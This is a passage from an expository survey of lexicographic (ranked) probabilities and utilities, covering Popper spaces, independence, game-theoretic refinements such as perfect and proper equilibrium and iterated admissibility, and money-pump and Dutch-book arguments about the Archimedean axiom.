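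With infinitely many states, the match between Popper spaces and lexicographic systems depends on countable additivity. Wolfgang Spohn proved in 1986 that countably additive Popper spaces correspond exactly to countably additive versions of what Halpern calls structured systems, in which each level is concentrated on an event that has probability zero on all earlier levels. This condition is slightly weaker than requiring disjoint supports. Suppose that level one is the uniform distribution on the numbers between 0 and 1, and that for each number a later level makes that number certain. Each single number has probability zero on level one, so the system is structured. But every event with probability 1 on level one contains some of these numbers, so the levels can't all have disjoint supports.

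Without countable additivity, the correspondence fails. The equal draw from the natural numbers defines a Popper space, in which each number in a set of five has probability 1/5 given that set. It has no lexicographic counterpart, for the reason already given. In another of Halpern's examples, every natural number is infinitely more likely than all smaller ones, so the largest member of any finite set has probability 1 given that set. A lexicographic system would need the level for 3 before the level for 2, the level for 4 before the level for 3, and so on, so it would have no first level.

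The requirement about larger conditioning events matters too. Suppose there are four states and the agent can condition only on pairs. Given w₁ or w₃, the probability of w₁ is ⅓. Given w₂ or w₄, the probability of w₄ is ⅓. Given w₁ or w₂, and given w₃ or w₄, each state has probability ½. Then w₃ is twice as likely as w₁, w₁ is as likely as w₂, w₂ is twice as likely as w₄, and w₄ is as likely as w₃, so w₃ would have to be four times as likely as itself. No lexicographic system agrees with these numbers, yet they break none of the three rules, because no pair contains another pair. A Popper space rules them out by requiring probabilities given all four states.

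Halpern treats all three forms as descriptions of uncertainty. He notes that if one instead treats them as descriptions of conditional preferences, as Geir Asheim and Andrés Perea do, conditional probabilities can represent some preferences that the other two can't, even with finitely many states.

### Independence splits into several notions

In ordinary probability theory, two uncertain quantities are independent if the probability of each pair of values is the product of their separate probabilities. Equivalently, learning the value of one quantity never changes an agent's preferences between bets on the other. Blume and colleagues show that these conditions are no longer equivalent without the Archimedean axiom, and credit the decisive example to Roger Myerson. It has three possible values for each quantity, shown here as rows and columns, with probabilities of this form:

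| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 − 2ε − 4ε² − 2ε³ − ε⁴ | ε | 2ε² |
| Row 2 | ε | ε² | ε³ |
| Row 3 | ε² | ε³ | ε⁴ |

In every row, column 1 is infinitely more likely than column 2, which is infinitely more likely than column 3. Whichever row the agent learns, it ranks bets on the columns by their payoff in column 1, then column 2, then column 3. The same is true of bets on the rows given any column. So learning one quantity never changes the agent's preferences between bets on the other.

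But no product of separate probabilities represents these preferences. Suppose the rows had probabilities r₁, r₂, r₃ and the columns c₁, c₂, c₃. The agent is indifferent between equal bets on row 1, column 2 and on row 2, column 1, so r₁c₂ = r₂c₁. It is also indifferent between equal bets on row 2, column 3 and on row 3, column 2, so r₂c₃ = r₃c₂. Multiplying the two equations and cancelling r₂c₂ gives r₁c₃ = r₃c₁. The agent would then be indifferent between equal bets on row 1, column 3 and on row 3, column 1, but it prefers the first because 2ε² is greater than ε². The factor of 2 has no effect on preferences within row 1 or within column 3, because any difference in payoff in a more likely cell there outweighs all differences in less likely cells.

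A weaker condition requires only that each joint probability be infinitely close to a product. Suppose that two coins both land heads with probability ¼ + ε, both land tails with probability ¼ + ε, and land in each of the two mixed ways with probability ¼ − ε. All four probabilities are infinitely close to ¼, the product of the probabilities for the separate coins. Yet the agent prefers to bet on heads for the second coin given that the first landed heads, and on tails given that the first landed tails. The condition therefore allows information about one quantity to change preferences about the other.

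The exact product rule has the opposite defect, since it can distinguish between agents who make all the same choices. An example of Halpern's can be pictured as two machines that each fail with probability ε. The failures are independent if the probability that both machines fail is ε², but not if it is ε³. In either case, the agent first considers what happens if neither machine fails, then what happens if exactly one fails, with equal weight on each, and then what happens if both fail. The agent therefore makes the same choices in both cases.

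Blume and colleagues handle this by counting a lexicographic system as strongly independent if at least one equivalent infinitesimal distribution satisfies the product rule. Halpern also studies approximate independence, under which learning that one event occurred changes the probability of another by at most an infinitesimal. Equivalent distributions always agree on whether it holds, but it isn't symmetric. Learning that the first machine failed raises the probability that both failed from ε² to ε, an infinitesimal change, but learning that both failed raises the probability that the first one failed from ε to 1.

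### Infinitesimal and infinite utilities

The same translation works for ranked utilities. Rizza (2015), in *Nonstandard utilities for lexicographically decomposable orderings*, shows that assigning r + εs to each point (r, s), where ε is any positive infinitesimal, gives a utility function for the lexicographic order of the plane, which no real-valued function can represent. There are uncountably many such functions, because there are uncountably many choices of ε. Each function maps every vertical line in the plane to numbers infinitely close to the line's r-coordinate. Rizza extends the result to any finite number of dimensions and to other rankings that decompose in a similar way.

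His theorems are about plain rankings, but because r + εs is linear, it also turns Hausner's pairs of expected utilities into single ones. For the agent who puts avoiding ruin first, one can give ruin the utility −1/ε, one dollar 0 and two dollars 1. The utility −1/ε is lower than every real number, as a strict priority requires. The agent still prefers a 1 percent chance of ruin to a 99 percent chance, because −0.01/ε is greater than −0.99/ε, whereas a utility of minus infinity would make the two equally bad.

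Infinite utilities don't have to lead to a lexicographic order, however. In *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization*, Lehmann uses them with ordinary probabilities but changes how the agent compares utilities. For positive utilities, x counts as larger than y only if (x − y)/x is positive and not infinitesimal. So if ε is a positive infinitesimal, 2ε counts as larger than ε, but 1 + 2ε and 1 + ε count as equal.

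Lehmann compares a lottery for a week in Hawaii with a second lottery that offers the same chance of the same trip and gives a free magazine to anyone who doesn't win. Hausner's agent always prefers the second lottery if it likes the magazine at all. Lehmann's agent may be indifferent, because the magazine is negligible next to Hawaii, but it still prefers the magazine to nothing when nothing larger is at stake. These preferences violate independence as well as the Archimedean axiom. Lehmann keeps a weaker form of independence, under which mixing two lotteries with a third can remove a preference between them only if the third is overwhelmingly better than both. Adding a constant to every utility can also change this agent's preferences. For example, it prefers a utility of 2ε to ε but is indifferent between 1 + 2ε and 1 + ε.

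Pedersen and Alexander look for a number system large enough for every hierarchy. Their numbers are formal power series, which are sums of terms such as 3ε² with real coefficients. The exponents can come from any ordered system with addition and subtraction, provided that the exponents in any one series are well-ordered. If 0 is the only exponent, the series are the real numbers. A series is positive if its first non-zero coefficient is positive. They prove that any totally ordered vector space fits inside such a system with its order intact. This strengthens Hausner and Wendel's older theorem on vector spaces, because series can also be multiplied and divided, as conditional probabilities require.

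Every coherent, complete ranking of gambles, on any set of states, therefore has expected values in a system of this kind. One of their examples is an agent who has ranked only individual states by likelihood. However many states there are, some infinitesimal-valued probability agrees with that ranking. A real-valued probability may not, because a large enough set of states can have more ranks than there are real numbers.

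### When beliefs and utilities are both ranked

Pedersen and Alexander assume that the outcomes of gambles are measured by a single real-valued utility. When the utilities are ranked too, a single number may not be enough to describe the weight of a state, even if the number can be infinitesimal.

Suppose the states are rain and dry weather, and the agent first minimises the chance of ruin and then maximises expected dollars. At the first level, it gives ruin the same weight in both states. At the second, it gives dollars a weight of 0.9 in rain and 0.1 in dry weather. The agent ranks lotteries the same way given either state, and its preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy independence. But it acts as if rain had probability ½ when ruin is at stake and 0.9 when only money is.

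No single probability for rain produces both weights. Nor does an infinitesimal adjustment help, because it could only replace ½ with a number infinitely close to ½, and the weight on dollars would then be infinitely close to ½ as well. Fishburn and LaValle's theory therefore uses a matrix for each state, which multiplies the vector of utilities. In this example the matrices are

rain: (½, 0 ; 0, 0.9)  dry: (½, 0 ; 0, 0.1)

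where the semicolon separates the first row from the second. The numbers on the diagonal are the state's weights on the two levels. The zero at the top right keeps dollars from affecting level one, as in the rule for changing the units of a vector utility.

The bottom-left entry lets level two depend on the state in which ruin occurs. Level one is the probability of avoiding ruin. Suppose the entry is 1,000 for rain and 0 for dry weather. Two acts that each carry a 1 percent chance of ruin, one only in rain and the other only in dry weather, tie on level one. On level two the agent prefers the act that risks ruin in dry weather, and would give up about 10 dollars to have the risk there rather than in rain. If the entry were 1,000 for both states, it would only add a multiple of level one to level two and would change no choice.

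One can still give each act a single value by adding ε times its level-two value to its level-one value. But that value is no longer a sum of probabilities multiplied by utilities, because the weight of rain depends on the kind of good at stake. Lehmann points out that in his theory subjective probabilities remain numbers.

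## Lexicographic beliefs in games

In a game, the states of the world are the other players' strategies. A player who thinks her opponents are rational may be certain that they will avoid some of their strategies, but she still has to choose sensibly in case they don't.

Suppose Row chooses between T and B while Column chooses between L and R. If Column plays L, both of Row's strategies give her a payoff of 1. If he plays R, T gives her 1 and B gives her 0. Column gets 1 from L and 0 from R whatever Row does, so Row expects L if she thinks he is rational. If her beliefs are a single probability distribution and she is certain of L, T and B have the same expected payoff, and she may play B. But T does as well as B against L and better against R, so B is weakly dominated, and playing it violates admissibility.

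Row would choose T if she gave R a chance of one in a million, but then she would no longer be certain that Column is rational. Samuelson (1992) pointed out that this conflict is a basic problem for game theory. Admissibility requires a player to treat every strategy of her opponent as possible, while confidence in his rationality requires her to rule some out. *Admissibility in Games* (Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Keisler 2008) resolves the conflict with ranked beliefs. If Row is certain of L on level one and of R on level two, T has the payoffs (1, 1) and B has (1, 0). She chooses T, although she considers R infinitely less likely than L.

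### Perfect and proper equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing only their own. Strategies may be mixed, meaning that a player randomises with fixed probabilities. In the game above, B and L form a Nash equilibrium, because Row cannot get more than 1 against L.

Reinhard Selten introduced perfect equilibrium in 1975 to exclude such cases. His definition supposes that players make mistakes with small probabilities. An equilibrium is perfect if some sequence of mixed-strategy profiles, each giving every pure strategy positive probability, converges to it, and each player's equilibrium strategy is a best reply to every profile in the sequence. If Column plays R by mistake with probability r, T yields 1 and B yields 1 − r, so B is not a best reply for any positive r. Only the equilibrium with T and L is perfect.

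*Lexicographic probabilities and equilibrium refinements* replaces the vanishing mistakes with ranked beliefs. In what it calls a lexicographic Nash equilibrium, each player has a strategy and a ranked list of distributions over the other players' strategies, subject to two conditions:

1. Each player's level-one belief matches the strategies that the others actually use.
2. If a player's level-one belief gives positive probability to an opponent's strategy, that strategy maximises the opponent's lexicographic expected utility.

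Neither condition restricts the lower levels of the players' beliefs. Those beliefs may therefore have only one level, and the equilibrium strategies are the same as in Nash equilibrium. In a two-player game, a Nash equilibrium is perfect exactly when the players can meet both conditions with beliefs that give each of the opponent's strategies positive probability at some level.

The proof converts ranked beliefs into small probabilities of mistakes, and converts such probabilities back into ranked beliefs. It replaces a two-level belief with the ordinary distribution (1 − r)·p₁ + r·p₂, where r is a small real number instead of an infinitesimal. Because a finite game has only finitely many strategies to compare, this distribution ranks them as the two levels do when r is small enough. Conversely, any sequence of distributions over finitely many strategies has a subsequence that can be written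 in this form, possibly with more levels, with fixed distributions and shrinking weights. Selten's players actually make mistakes, whereas in the ranked version the mistakes exist only in the other players' lower-level beliefs.

Perfect equilibrium doesn't restrict which mistakes are more likely. The next table shows Row's payoffs in an example from the same paper. The game is symmetric, so Column gets from L, C and R what Row gets from T, M and B.

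| Row's strategy | Against L | Against C | Against R |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| M | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 3 |

The Nash equilibria are T with L, M with C, and B with R. T with L is not perfect, because M weakly dominates T, but M with C is. If Row expects C on level one, L on level two and R on level three, her payoffs are (2, 1, 2) from M and (2, 0, 3) from B, so she plays M. In Selten's terms, M is a best reply as long as Column plays L by mistake at least as often as R.

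But Column has little reason to make that mistake. Against M, L gives him a payoff of 1, while R and C each give him 2. Roger Myerson's proper equilibrium (1978) requires worse mistakes to be much rarer than less serious ones. For a small ε > 0, he considers mixed strategies that give every strategy positive probability. If one strategy is a worse reply than another, it has at most ε times the other's probability. A proper equilibrium is a limit of such mixed strategies as ε goes to zero.

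The version with ranked beliefs needs no ε. As before, the beliefs must give every strategy positive probability on some level. They must also respect preferences, meaning that if Column prefers one of his strategies to another, given his own ranked beliefs, Row must consider the preferred one infinitely more likely. In two-player games, the equilibria that meet these conditions are exactly Myerson's proper equilibria. In the example, M with C is not proper. Column expects M and therefore prefers R to L, so R must come before L in Row's beliefs, and Row then prefers B to M. B with R is proper because Row can expect R, then C, then L, which is the order of Column's preferences when he expects B, and the same holds with the players reversed.

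These results depend on allowing the levels to overlap. The paper shows this with a variant of matching pennies, and the following game works the same way. Row gets 1 from T against L and −1 against C, and the reverse from B. Column's payoffs are the opposite of hers. Column also has a strategy R that always gives him −2, against which Row gets 2 from T and 0 from B. In the only equilibrium, Row mixes T and B evenly and Column mixes L and C evenly, so Row must be indifferent between T and B. If her second level were certain of R, she would prefer T. She remains indifferent if it gives C and R probability ½ each, since T and B are then both worth ½ on that level, but this puts C on both levels.

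With more than two players, perfect and proper equilibrium also require that any two players have the same beliefs about a third and that players' beliefs satisfy the strong form of independence. Full support alone then guarantees only a Nash equilibrium in admissible strategies.

### Assuming that the opponent is rational

In equilibrium, players' level-one beliefs about each other are correct. Other work studies what players will do if they are merely rational, think the others are rational, think the others think so, and so on. If rationality includes admissibility, the natural guess is that they will play strategies that survive iterated admissibility. This procedure deletes every player's weakly dominated strategies, then those that are weakly dominated in the smaller game, and repeats until nothing changes.

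Catonini and De Vito (2023), in *Cautious Belief and Iterated Admissibility*, illustrate the procedure with a game in which Row can stay out or choose between X and Y, while Column chooses between X and Y. The table shows Row's payoff first.

| | Column plays X | Column plays Y |
|---|---|---|
| Row stays out | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Row plays X | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Row plays Y | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Y is always worse for Row than staying out, so it is eliminated first. Column's Y is then weakly dominated by X, because it gives the same payoff if Row stays out and a lower one if she plays X. Once Column's Y is eliminated, Row prefers X, which gives her 3.

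Column's step in this argument ignores the possibility that Row plays Y, but admissibility requires him to take every possibility into account. Brandenburger and colleagues therefore need a form of belief weaker than certainty, which they call assumption. A player assumes an event if she considers it infinitely more likely than its complement, as Blume and colleagues define this for ranked beliefs, and if every part of the event can affect her preferences. When the levels are disjoint, this means that the event has probability 1 at every level down to some point and 0 at every level after it, and that the levels down to that point together cover the event.

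Unlike ordinary belief, assumption doesn't carry over to larger events. If Column's first-level belief is that Row stays out, his second-level belief is that she plays X and his third-level belief is that she plays Y, he assumes that she stays out. He doesn't assume that she either stays out or plays Y, because he considers X infinitely more likely than Y.

The theory describes beliefs about beliefs by giving each player a set of types. Each type has ranked beliefs about the other player's strategy and type. A player is rational if she rules nothing out and her strategy maximises her lexicographic expected utility. The consequences of rationality depend on which types exist. Suppose that Row's only type expects Column to play Y at the first level of her beliefs and X at the second, so she stays out. Column's only type expects her to stay out at the first level, play Y at the second and play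 X at the third, so he plays Y. Each assumes that the other is rational, assumes that the other assumes this, and so on, but the result is not the iteratively admissible one.

With only one type for Row, X and Y are both irrational for her, so Column can rank Y above X. If we add a type of Row that expects Column to play X, that type plays X herself. A Column who assumes that Row is rational must then rank both staying out and X above Y, so he plays X. Brandenburger and colleagues generalise this with complete type structures, which contain a type for every ranked belief that rules nothing out, and at least one type whose beliefs rule something out. They prove that in a complete structure, rationality and m rounds of assuming it lead to exactly the strategies that survive m + 1 rounds of deletion. In the example, rationality alone excludes Y for Row, one round of assumption leads Column to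 play X, and two rounds lead Row to play X.

### The impossibility result and the replies to it

Common assumption of rationality continues the m rounds without end. Brandenburger and colleagues prove that it is impossible in any type structure that is both complete and continuous, unless each player is indifferent between all their strategies whatever the other player does. Continuity means roughly that types close to each other have similar beliefs.

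The reason is that a ranked belief has finitely many levels. Under common assumption, Row must assume that Column is rational, that he is rational and assumes that she is, and so on. Each event in this sequence is part of the one before. If her beliefs stopped covering two of these events at the same level, the events could differ only by boundary points. In a complete and continuous structure, however, each event is smaller than the one before by more than boundary points, so each needs its own level, closer to the top. Row eventually reaches level one and has no levels left for the remaining events. Brandenburger and colleagues note that adding infinitely many levels at the bottom would probably not help, because the smaller events must fit between the top and a level finitely far below it. They leave open whether a hierarchy with no top level would help.

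The result does not affect the analysis of any one finite game, where deletion stops after some number of rounds and a corresponding number of rounds of assumption is enough. But that number varies from game to game, so we lack a single condition that leads to iterated admissibility in all finite games.

Dekel and colleagues found that the impossibility does not depend on requiring levels to have essentially disjoint supports, and that it holds under all three definitions of assumption they consider. Keisler and Lee (2023), in *Common Assumption of Rationality*, instead dropped continuity. For every finite two-player game, they construct a complete but discontinuous structure in which common assumption is possible. They also show that whenever common assumption is possible in a complete structure, it yields exactly the iteratively admissible strategies.

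Keisler and Lee show that some complete, continuous structure generates the same beliefs about beliefs as a structure that allows common assumption. So an excess of beliefs about beliefs can't fully explain why common assumption fails in complete, continuous structures. The two structures they compare differ in which sets of types count as open. To assume an event, a player must give positive probability to every part of it that an open set picks out, so players must be more cautious when there are more open sets. Keisler and Lee build their structure separately for each game, and they do not know whether one structure could serve all games with the same strategies.

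Other replies require less caution. Keisler and Lee report that Yang's weak assumption (2015) counts only the parts of an event that correspond to different strategies. A finite game has finitely many strategies, so the shrinking events eventually stop losing strategies, and a single level can then cover all the remaining events. Common weak assumption is possible in a continuous complete structure and leads to iterated admissibility.

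Catonini and De Vito's cautious belief also distinguishes only strategies, but it uses Lo's definition of "infinitely more likely". A player considers one event infinitely more likely than another if she prefers a bet on the first to a bet on the second, whatever the sizes of the prizes. This definition avoids the oddity of the coin whose levels overlap. It makes heads-or-tails infinitely more likely than the edge, because a bet on heads-or-tails always has the higher value on level one. Common cautious belief is possible in the universal structure, which contains all hierarchies of ranked beliefs, and it too leads to iterated admissibility. The result also holds when everyone is certain that everyone is cautious, whereas assumption sometimes requires players to allow for incautious opponents.

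*Forcing Iterated Admissibility in Strategic Belief Models* (2012) weakens completeness and uses forcing, a technique from set theory, to make common assumption yield iterated admissibility. According to *A Conceptually Well-Founded Characterization of Iterated Admissibility* (2019), Perea's version of common assumption can hold even with finitely many types. Halpern and Pass's *A Logical Characterization of Iterated Admissibility* (2009) uses only ordinary probabilities, and its result holds in all structures, complete or not, so ranked beliefs are a natural way to justify iterated admissibility but not a necessary one.

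### Many ranked beliefs, one preference

In the first game, Row was certain of L on level one and of R on level two. Mixing level one into level two doesn't change Row's choices, so level two could instead give L and R probability ½ each. Lee (2012) points out in *Non-Redundant Borel Space of Lexicographic Expected Utility Preferences* that uncountably many ranked beliefs represent each such preference.

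This matters little for a single decision, but it causes trouble when players have beliefs about each other's beliefs. Suppose that Row is certain on level one that Column has type t and on level two that he has type t′, and that the two types have different lists of distributions but the same preferences. Row's levels are formally disjoint, so level two looks like what she would believe if she learned that t was false. But she could never learn this from Column's choices. Requiring disjoint levels therefore rules out very little once a structure contains such duplicates. Lee's preliminary paper proves that one can remove the duplicates by selecting exactly one list of the shortest possible length for each preference, in a way that is regular enough to construct beliefs about beliefs.

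The duplicates also complicate the definition of assumption. Row's list with ½ on each strategy gives L positive probability on level two, so the list fails the test for disjoint levels, although she still assumes L. Dekel and colleagues repair the test by allowing a lower level to give the event positive probability, provided that within the event this level is a linear combination of the levels above the cut-off. They also report Lee's simpler criterion, that a player assumes an event exactly when at least one of the lists representing her preferences passes the original test.

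## Do coherence arguments need the Archimedean axiom?

Coherence arguments defend the axioms of expected utility theory by showing that people who violate them make choices that are bad by their own standards. Such a person might pay for something she could have kept for free, accept bets that together guarantee a loss, or choose one option when another is better in some respects and worse in none. These arguments give some support to completeness, transitivity and independence, although the case for completeness is disputed. They support the Archimedean axiom much less, because agents with strict priorities also avoid nearly all of these bad choices.

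### Money pumps

In an example from Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), a professor has cyclic preferences over three contracts. He prefers a full professorship at 5,000 dollars to an associate professorship at 5,500, the associate professorship to an assistant professorship at 6,000, and the assistant professorship to the full one. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022), the dean charges him 20 dollars per swap. He starts with the full professorship and swaps it for the assistant post, then for the associate post, then for the full one again. He ends with his original contract and 60 dollars less.

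A professor who foresaw this would stop after the first swap, so Gustafsson uses a pump that also works on people with foresight. The dean offers to let the professor keep the full professorship for good if he pays 20 dollars now. If he refuses, the dean will offer him the associate post, and if he refuses that too, the assistant post. The professor reasons backwards from the last offer, where he would take the assistant post over the full one. At the second offer he would therefore be choosing between the associate and assistant posts, and he would take the associate one. So his choice now is between the associate post and the full professorship less 20 dollars, and he pays. If he had refused all three offers, he would have kept the full professorship for free.

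A similar money pump supports independence. Suppose someone prefers A to B, but prefers an even chance of B or C to an even chance of A or C. She holds a ticket that yields B on heads and C on tails. Before the toss, an exploiter offers to replace it with a ticket that is a cent worse on both sides. If she declines and the coin lands heads, he will offer her A in exchange for B. She knows she would accept, so declining the first offer would give her an even chance of A or C, which she likes less than her own ticket minus a cent. She therefore pays the cent, although she could have kept her original ticket for free by declining both offers.

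Hausner's theorem also needs independence for indifference, and this pump can be adapted to support that condition. The agent described earlier is indifferent between prizes A and B but prefers an even chance of A or C to an even chance of B or C. If the agent also cares about money, it prefers B to A minus a cent. But if its preference between the two mixtures is worth more than a cent, it still prefers the first mixture when A is replaced by A minus a cent. The pump exploits this reversal.

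These arguments assume that anyone who prefers one thing to another would pay some small amount to get the one they prefer. This assumption is about prices, not probabilities, and agents with strict priorities can satisfy it. For example, the agent who puts avoiding ruin first would pay ten cents to get $2 instead of $1, because it prefers $1.90 to $1.

### Why strict priorities resist the pump

No exploiter can money-pump an agent whose preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy independence, even if they violate the Archimedean axiom. Suppose the agent knows in advance every offer and chance event it may face, there are finitely many of them, and it reasons backwards as the professor did. It then ends up with a lottery it considers at least as good as the lottery from any other plan.

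The proof also works backwards. At a final choice, completeness and transitivity ensure that some option is at least as good as all the others, and the agent takes it. At any earlier point, the induction hypothesis is that the claim holds for everything that can follow.

1. If a chance event comes next, then on each branch the agent will get a lottery at least as good as any other it could get there. Replace the lotteries of some other plan with these, one branch at a time. By independence, each replacement leaves the whole mixture at least as good as before, so by transitivity the final mixture is at least as good as the one the other plan offers.
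2. If a choice comes next, the agent compares the lotteries to which its options would lead and takes the best. By transitivity, this lottery is at least as good as that of any plan that starts with any of the options.

Repeating these steps leads back to the start. Refusing every offer is one of the plans, so the agent never ends up with a lottery it likes less than the one it could have kept. The proof does not depend on the Archimedean axiom.

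Gustafsson grants this point in a footnote. His example is Stochastic Leximin, a rule meant to minimise the chance of the worst outcome first, then the chance of the second worst, and so on. It satisfies the other three axioms, and he cites an unpublished manuscript by Kacper Kowalczyk for the claim that an agent who follows it cannot be pumped into a sure loss. So if we accept the pumps for those three axioms, we get Hausner's vectors of expected utilities, which can have more than one level.

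The proof doesn't cover endless series of offers, but these are a problem for everyone, including agents who satisfy the Archimedean axiom. Suppose an exploiter keeps offering one more dollar, on the condition that anyone who accepts every offer must return all the money and pay a fee. Someone who prefers more money to less seems to have reason to accept each offer, but would lose money by accepting them all. Gustafsson argues that backward reasoning blocks this conclusion.

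An agent can pay any sum for a tiny gain on its first level without being exploited. Suppose that the ruin agent has a million dollars and a one in a billion chance of ruin, and that a seller offers to remove the risk for 999,999 dollars. The agent accepts, because it prefers having one dollar and no chance of ruin to what it had before. To complete a pump, the seller would have to lead the agent back to the original risk without returning the money, and the agent would refuse any trade that raised its chance of ruin. The professor, by contrast, ends up with something he likes less than what he started with.

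### The direct argument for continuity

Gustafsson claims to have only "almost a money-pump argument" for the Archimedean axiom, which he calls Continuity. He first shows that an agent who satisfies the other three axioms can violate it in just two ways. Suppose the agent prefers A to B and B to C. A pessimist prefers B to every mixture of A and C, however small the chance of C. An optimist prefers every such mixture to B, however small the chance of A. The ruin agent is a pessimist, and someone who would give up any earthly good for the slightest chance of salvation is an optimist.

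The pessimist's pump uses a lottery that pays two dollars but carries a tiny chance of ruin. The exploiter offers a sure $1.50 in exchange, and the agent accepts however small the chance of ruin is. The agent gives up 50 cents to be rid of a lottery that can be arbitrarily close to a sure two dollars. In the optimist's pump, an agent with a sure two dollars gives up 50 cents for a chance of salvation, however small, and is almost certain to end up with only $1.50.

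Neither agent suffers a sure loss, so Gustafsson needs a stronger principle than the one behind the other pumps. His Principle of Limit Unexploitability forbids an agent from making a trade that is arbitrarily likely to leave it with what it could have kept by walking away, minus a fixed amount. He concedes that this principle may be less plausible than a ban on sure losses, but still finds it compelling.

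The ruin agent meets the other premises. Its preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy independence, and it will pay small amounts for what it prefers. The argument therefore depends on the limit principle, which is very close to the axiom. Applied to the pessimist, the principle requires the agent to refuse to exchange the lottery for 1.50 at some small enough chance of ruin. The lottery is then at least as good as 1.50, and by independence a lottery with a slightly smaller chance of ruin is better than 1.50. The Archimedean axiom requires just this of two dollars, 1.50 and ruin, so someone who doubts the axiom has the same reason to doubt the principle.

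A separate difficulty is Gustafsson's assumption that if certain preferences force an agent to violate a requirement of rationality in some possible situation, then rationality rules out those preferences in every situation. In any actual situation, the chance of ruin is a definite number. If it is one in a trillion, an ordinary expected utility maximiser who values money at its face value and ruin at less than about minus 500 billion dollars also takes the 1.50. The pessimist differs from this agent only in its choices across an endless range of cases, so no single case shows the pessimist to be irrational.

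Someone who will almost certainly pay and get nothing back has not necessarily been exploited. A homeowner who pays 40 dollars to insure against a 1 in 1,000 risk of fire gets nothing back 99.9 percent of the time. The pessimist differs from her in that the price it will pay doesn't fall towards zero as the risk does.

An agent that ranks any reduction in the risk of ruin above any amount of money can spend everything it has on tiny reductions. Suppose the agent has 1,000 dollars and a one in a billion chance of ruin, and a seller offers to halve the remaining risk for one dollar, as many times as the agent likes. The agent buys a thousand times and has no money left. An expected utility maximiser whose utility is linear in money, and who counts ruin as a loss of a million dollars, doesn't buy even once, because the first halving is worth a twentieth of a cent to it.

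Gustafsson considers the reply that an agent might prefer A to C by an infinite amount. He calls such an agent fanatic, because it would pay any finite sum for any improvement in its chances, but he adds in a footnote that infinite differences "may be precisely what could justify this kind of fanatic behaviour". He concludes that the argument seems compelling for agents without rationally allowed infinite differences in preference. An agent with strict priorities has such differences, so the argument works against it only if we have already decided that rationality forbids them.

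### Bets

Betting arguments, also called Dutch book arguments, concern an agent's degrees of belief. If these violate the rules of probability, a bookmaker can offer bets that the agent accepts one by one but that together guarantee a loss. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), which examines results cited in support of expected utility, Elliott Thornley points out that these arguments constrain beliefs, not preferences.

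Ranked beliefs avoid sure loss. Suppose utility equals money and an agent accepts a bet if its list of expected values, one per level, is at or above zero in the lexicographic order. Sums of such lists are also at or above zero, so the combined list for any finite set of accepted bets is too. A sure loss would have a negative expected value on level one, because the level-one probabilities add up to 1, so its list would be below zero. The agent's bets therefore can't add up to a sure loss.

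If there are no null events, the bets the agent accepts also can't add up to a combination that may lose but never wins. By admissibility, the agent prefers not betting to such a combination, so the combined list would be below zero.

Ordinary beliefs that give some states probability zero fail this stricter test. Suppose an agent gives each face of a die probability 1/6 and the edges probability zero. One bet wins a dollar on odd faces and loses a dollar on even ones. Another wins a dollar on even faces, loses a dollar on odd ones, and loses five dollars if the die lands on an edge. Both have expected value zero, so the agent may accept both. Together they pay nothing on any face and lose five dollars on an edge. An agent who gives the edges positive probability on level two accepts the first bet but refuses the second, which has expected value 0 on level one and −5 on level two.

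An agent can also pass the stricter test with ordinary probabilities that are all positive. So betting arguments neither undermine nor support the Archimedean axiom. Ranked beliefs also barely change the prices an agent will pay. The die agent with ranked beliefs buys a ticket that pays a dollar on face 1 at any price below a sixth of a dollar and refuses it at any price above. Level two matters only when the price is exactly a sixth. The agent then refuses to buy, because it would lose the price if the die landed on an edge, but is willing to sell, because it would keep the price in that case.

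### Dominance in a disc of payoffs

Dominance arguments rule out every option dominated by another available option, as admissibility requires. Suppose there are two states, an option yields x in one and y in the other, and the available pairs (x, y) form the disc x² + y² ≤ 1. The point (1, 0) is undominated because every other point in the disc has x < 1.

No strictly positive weights on the states select this point. If the weights are a and b, the best point is the one on the circle in the direction (a, b), and its y is positive whenever b is. With weights of 0.999 and 0.001, for example, the agent chooses y of about 0.001 and gives up about 0.0000005 of x. The circle is vertical at (1, 0), so small increases in y from there reduce x very little, and any positive weight on y is enough to justify them.

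The weights (1, 0) select the point (1, 0) from the disc, but from the square where x and y each range from 0 to 1, they permit the choice of (1, 0) even though (1, 1) dominates it. An agent who puts the first state on level one and the second on level two chooses (1, 0) from the disc and (1, 1) from the square.

The same holds for any finite number of states and any convex set of payoffs. An option is undominated exactly when some ranked list of beliefs without null events makes it optimal. One direction is the admissibility result that Blume and colleagues proved. The repeated separation behind Hausner's theorem gives the other:

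1. Take an undominated option. Let d be any positive multiple of a change from it to another available option, or no change at all, and let r be any pure gain, which is negative in no state and positive in at least one.
2. The differences r − d form a convex cone. It doesn't contain zero, because a change equal to a pure gain would mean that the option was dominated.
3. Separating the cone in rounds gives a list of weights that ranks every r − d above zero. This includes a gain in any single state, so every state has positive weight on some level once we remove negative weights as before.
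4. Stop the list at the level where the last state first gets positive weight. If some change d still ranked above zero, then a small enough gain in that last state, minus d, would rank below zero, which contradicts step 3.

In 1953, Kenneth Arrow, Edward Barankin and David Blackwell showed that in a closed, bounded, convex set, every undominated option is a limit of options that strictly positive weights select. In the disc, weights such as (0.99, 0.01) and (0.999, 0.001) select points that approach (1, 0) without reaching it. If the set consists of finitely many options and their mixtures, it has corners and flat sides instead of a curved edge, and strictly positive weights select every undominated option. An observer who saw only an agent's choice from one such set would not need levels to explain it.

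This is relevant to the complete class theorem, which grew out of the statistician Abraham Wald's work on decision rules. As *There are no coherence theorems* states it, a policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some distribution that gives every possible set of circumstances positive probability. This holds for finitely many policies and their mixtures, but not in general, as (1, 0) in the disc shows. Thornley stresses that the theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences. It also assumes a real-valued payoff in each set of circumstances, so it can't be used to argue against strict priorities between kinds of outcome, such as ruin and money.

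### The axiom as a norm

If exploitation and dominance don't settle the matter, the case for the axiom has to rest on its plausibility. Its defenders appeal to everyday choices. *Continuity and catastrophic risk* (Stefánsson 2021) gives the example of someone who drops a five-pound note, crosses the street and goes back for it, accepting a slightly higher chance of being hit by a car. People who do this don't give survival strict priority over money.

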